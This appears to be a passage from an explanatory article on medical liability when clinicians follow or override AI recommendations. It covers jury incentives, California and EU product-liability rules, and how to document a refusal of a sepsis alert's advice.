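These results give clinicians a reason to follow advice they doubt. Suppose, purely for illustration, that jurors would hold a doctor liable in 50% of cases where she followed wrong advice and 75% of cases where she refused right advice. Suppose also that every wrong choice leads to harm and a lawsuit. If p is the chance that the advice is wrong, then:

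- risk of liability if she follows = p × 0.50
- risk of liability if she refuses = (1 − p) × 0.75

A doctor who thinks the advice is 55% likely to be wrong has a legal risk of about 28% if she follows it and 34% if she refuses, so she is safer following advice she believes is probably wrong. The two risks are equal when she thinks the advice is 60% likely to be wrong. But if both mistakes would harm the patient equally, she should refuse whenever that likelihood is above 50%. Between 50% and 60%, her legal interest conflicts with her patient's interest.

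Above 60%, the conflict disappears because refusing is likely enough to prevent the harm that would lead to a lawsuit. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both chemotherapy studies, similarly advised in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still not follow it. The legal pressure is therefore strongest when a doctor has only a mild doubt, such as when she notices small signs of improvement that the software has not registered.

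### Blame without control

Many clinicians think it unfair for them to carry this risk. According to the European Institute of Bioethics' *AI in healthcare*, a 2025 paper in JAMA Health Forum argues that doctors are expected to rely on AI to reduce errors but are also held responsible for knowing when to override it. The paper cites a case study in which people placed almost all the responsibility on the humans even though an AI had assisted them. It warns that the burden of deciding when to trust the software could cause burnout and more errors.

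The argument against punishing a clinician for a mistake is strongest when someone else controls her working conditions. A doctor who has to approve 400 recommendations in a shift did not choose the software, its threshold or her workload. If she misses an incorrect recommendation, punishing her does not change the conditions that made the mistake likely.

The usual reply is that a clinician with no liability has less reason to check. If software recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse knows that nobody can blame her for following it, the patient loses some of the protection her attention provides. An early version of California's AB 2575 would have declared that employers should not penalize workers for relying in good faith on technology the employers had approved. *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that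 the bill's author agreed to remove that statement.

Neither side has much direct evidence. The mock-jury studies measure what jurors think, so they cannot show whether fear of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful or only more obedient. Giving clinicians immunity for following advice, but not for refusing it, would add to the pressure to follow it. A better compromise is to keep the clinician liable for harm she had the time, information and authority to prevent, and to make the hospital liable for the rest. The standard of care already allows this, because it is based on what a careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances.

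### Hospitals and developers in California

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in court that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule is section 1714.46 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. It came from AB 316, which the State Assembly passed in its final form by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*.

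The rule only removes a defence and does not create a new claim, so an injured patient still has to prove, for example, that the hospital was negligent in choosing the software or in leaving too few staff to check it. The rule also applies to anyone who used the AI, including doctors, so a doctor cannot escape blame by saying that the software made the decision.

Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and present evidence that others share the fault. A developer could therefore tell the jury that a nurse should have noticed the wrong dose and ask it to assign her most of the blame. The vetoed AB 2575 would not have prevented this argument.

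Like AB 1979, section 1714.46 covers only AI, so it does not affect lawsuits over older alerts that follow fixed rules. Patients who lose care because an insurer stops paying may have to rely on contract law, as in the UnitedHealth case.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. A patient seeking compensation under it must prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove negligence.

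A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, so a patient could argue that a developer should have allowed for automation bias. For a product meant to prevent harm, such as a sepsis alert, courts must also consider any failure to prevent it. One missed case would not by itself prove a defect. The law firm Matheson points out in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that regulatory approval does not rule out a defect.

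Patients rarely have access to the evidence inside a medical program. If a patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

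The Directive also differs from California law on a clinician's failure to override. Under Article 13, a developer remains fully liable to the patient even if a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm. If defective software recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse misses the error, the patient can recover full damages from the developer. National law may then let the developer seek a share from the hospital or the nurse.

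A hospital that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, but the Directive requires that use to be commercial, and a public hospital might argue that its use is not. A hospital that buys a program and orders staff to obey it probably does not become a manufacturer, because the order does not change the product. A harmed patient would then have to sue the hospital under ordinary negligence law.

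The Directive covers products that companies first sell or put into use from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction in May made the start a day earlier. Member states had to write the rules into national law by the same date. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other states had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). On 4 December, Matheson reported that Ireland had still not published a draft, although its government had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

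A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for some of these rights. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, and the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

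The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI liability rules back, while the centre-right considers the AI Act sufficient, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

Under Italy's own rules, courts have been able since 30 September 2026 to order a party or an outsider to disclose an AI system's logs and information about human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. If harm follows a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused it unless the defendant shows otherwise. These rules could eventually help patients whose hospital gave nobody real authority to override a system, but the AI Act's oversight duties for medical devices do not apply until August 2028.

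### What to write down when refusing

A clinician who departs from an output should record her reasons at the time. The note can be short. In this invented example, a doctor refuses a sepsis alert's advice to give fluids:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The output and the time | 02:10, sepsis alert recommends two litres of fluid |
| The facts against it | Swollen ankles, crackles in both lungs, weak heart on last month's scan |
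| What she did instead | Took blood cultures, started antibiotics, withheld the fluid |
| Whom she consulted | Intensive-care doctor, by phone at 02:20, who agreed |
| When she will reconsider | Re-examine at 03:00, or sooner if blood pressure falls |

If the patient dies, this note helps an expert judge whether a careful doctor could have made the same choice. It shows that the doctor considered the alert, had facts the software may have lacked, and gave the rest of the standard treatment. If she writes only "disagree with alert", the note offers her little protection, because it proves that she saw the warning but doesn't show why she rejected it.

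The same note can hurt her. If she wrote that she would return at 03:00 and the log shows she came back at 05:30, the patient's lawyer will use her own plan against her. An expert may also think her reasons were poor. Leaving the note out would not solve this, because the software usually records the alert and when she dismissed it. Adding a reason after the patient gets worse is riskier still, since the time of the entry may make it look like an excuse.

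Doctors' notes on many patients can be evidence against the hospital or the developer. If 40 doctors have written that the alert mistakes the effects of leukemia for sepsis, the hospital would struggle to argue that the next such error was unforeseeable. The notes could also be evidence against a doctor who gives the same reason for every refusal. S. 2997's limits on sharing override data would not apply in malpractice cases.

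If only refusals require a note, a tired doctor has one more reason to accept the AI's advice. A hospital can reduce that pressure by keeping the form short and also asking for a reason when she follows unusual advice, such as a dose five times the standard one. If the advice turns out to be wrong, she may need that record as much as she would need a record of a refusal.
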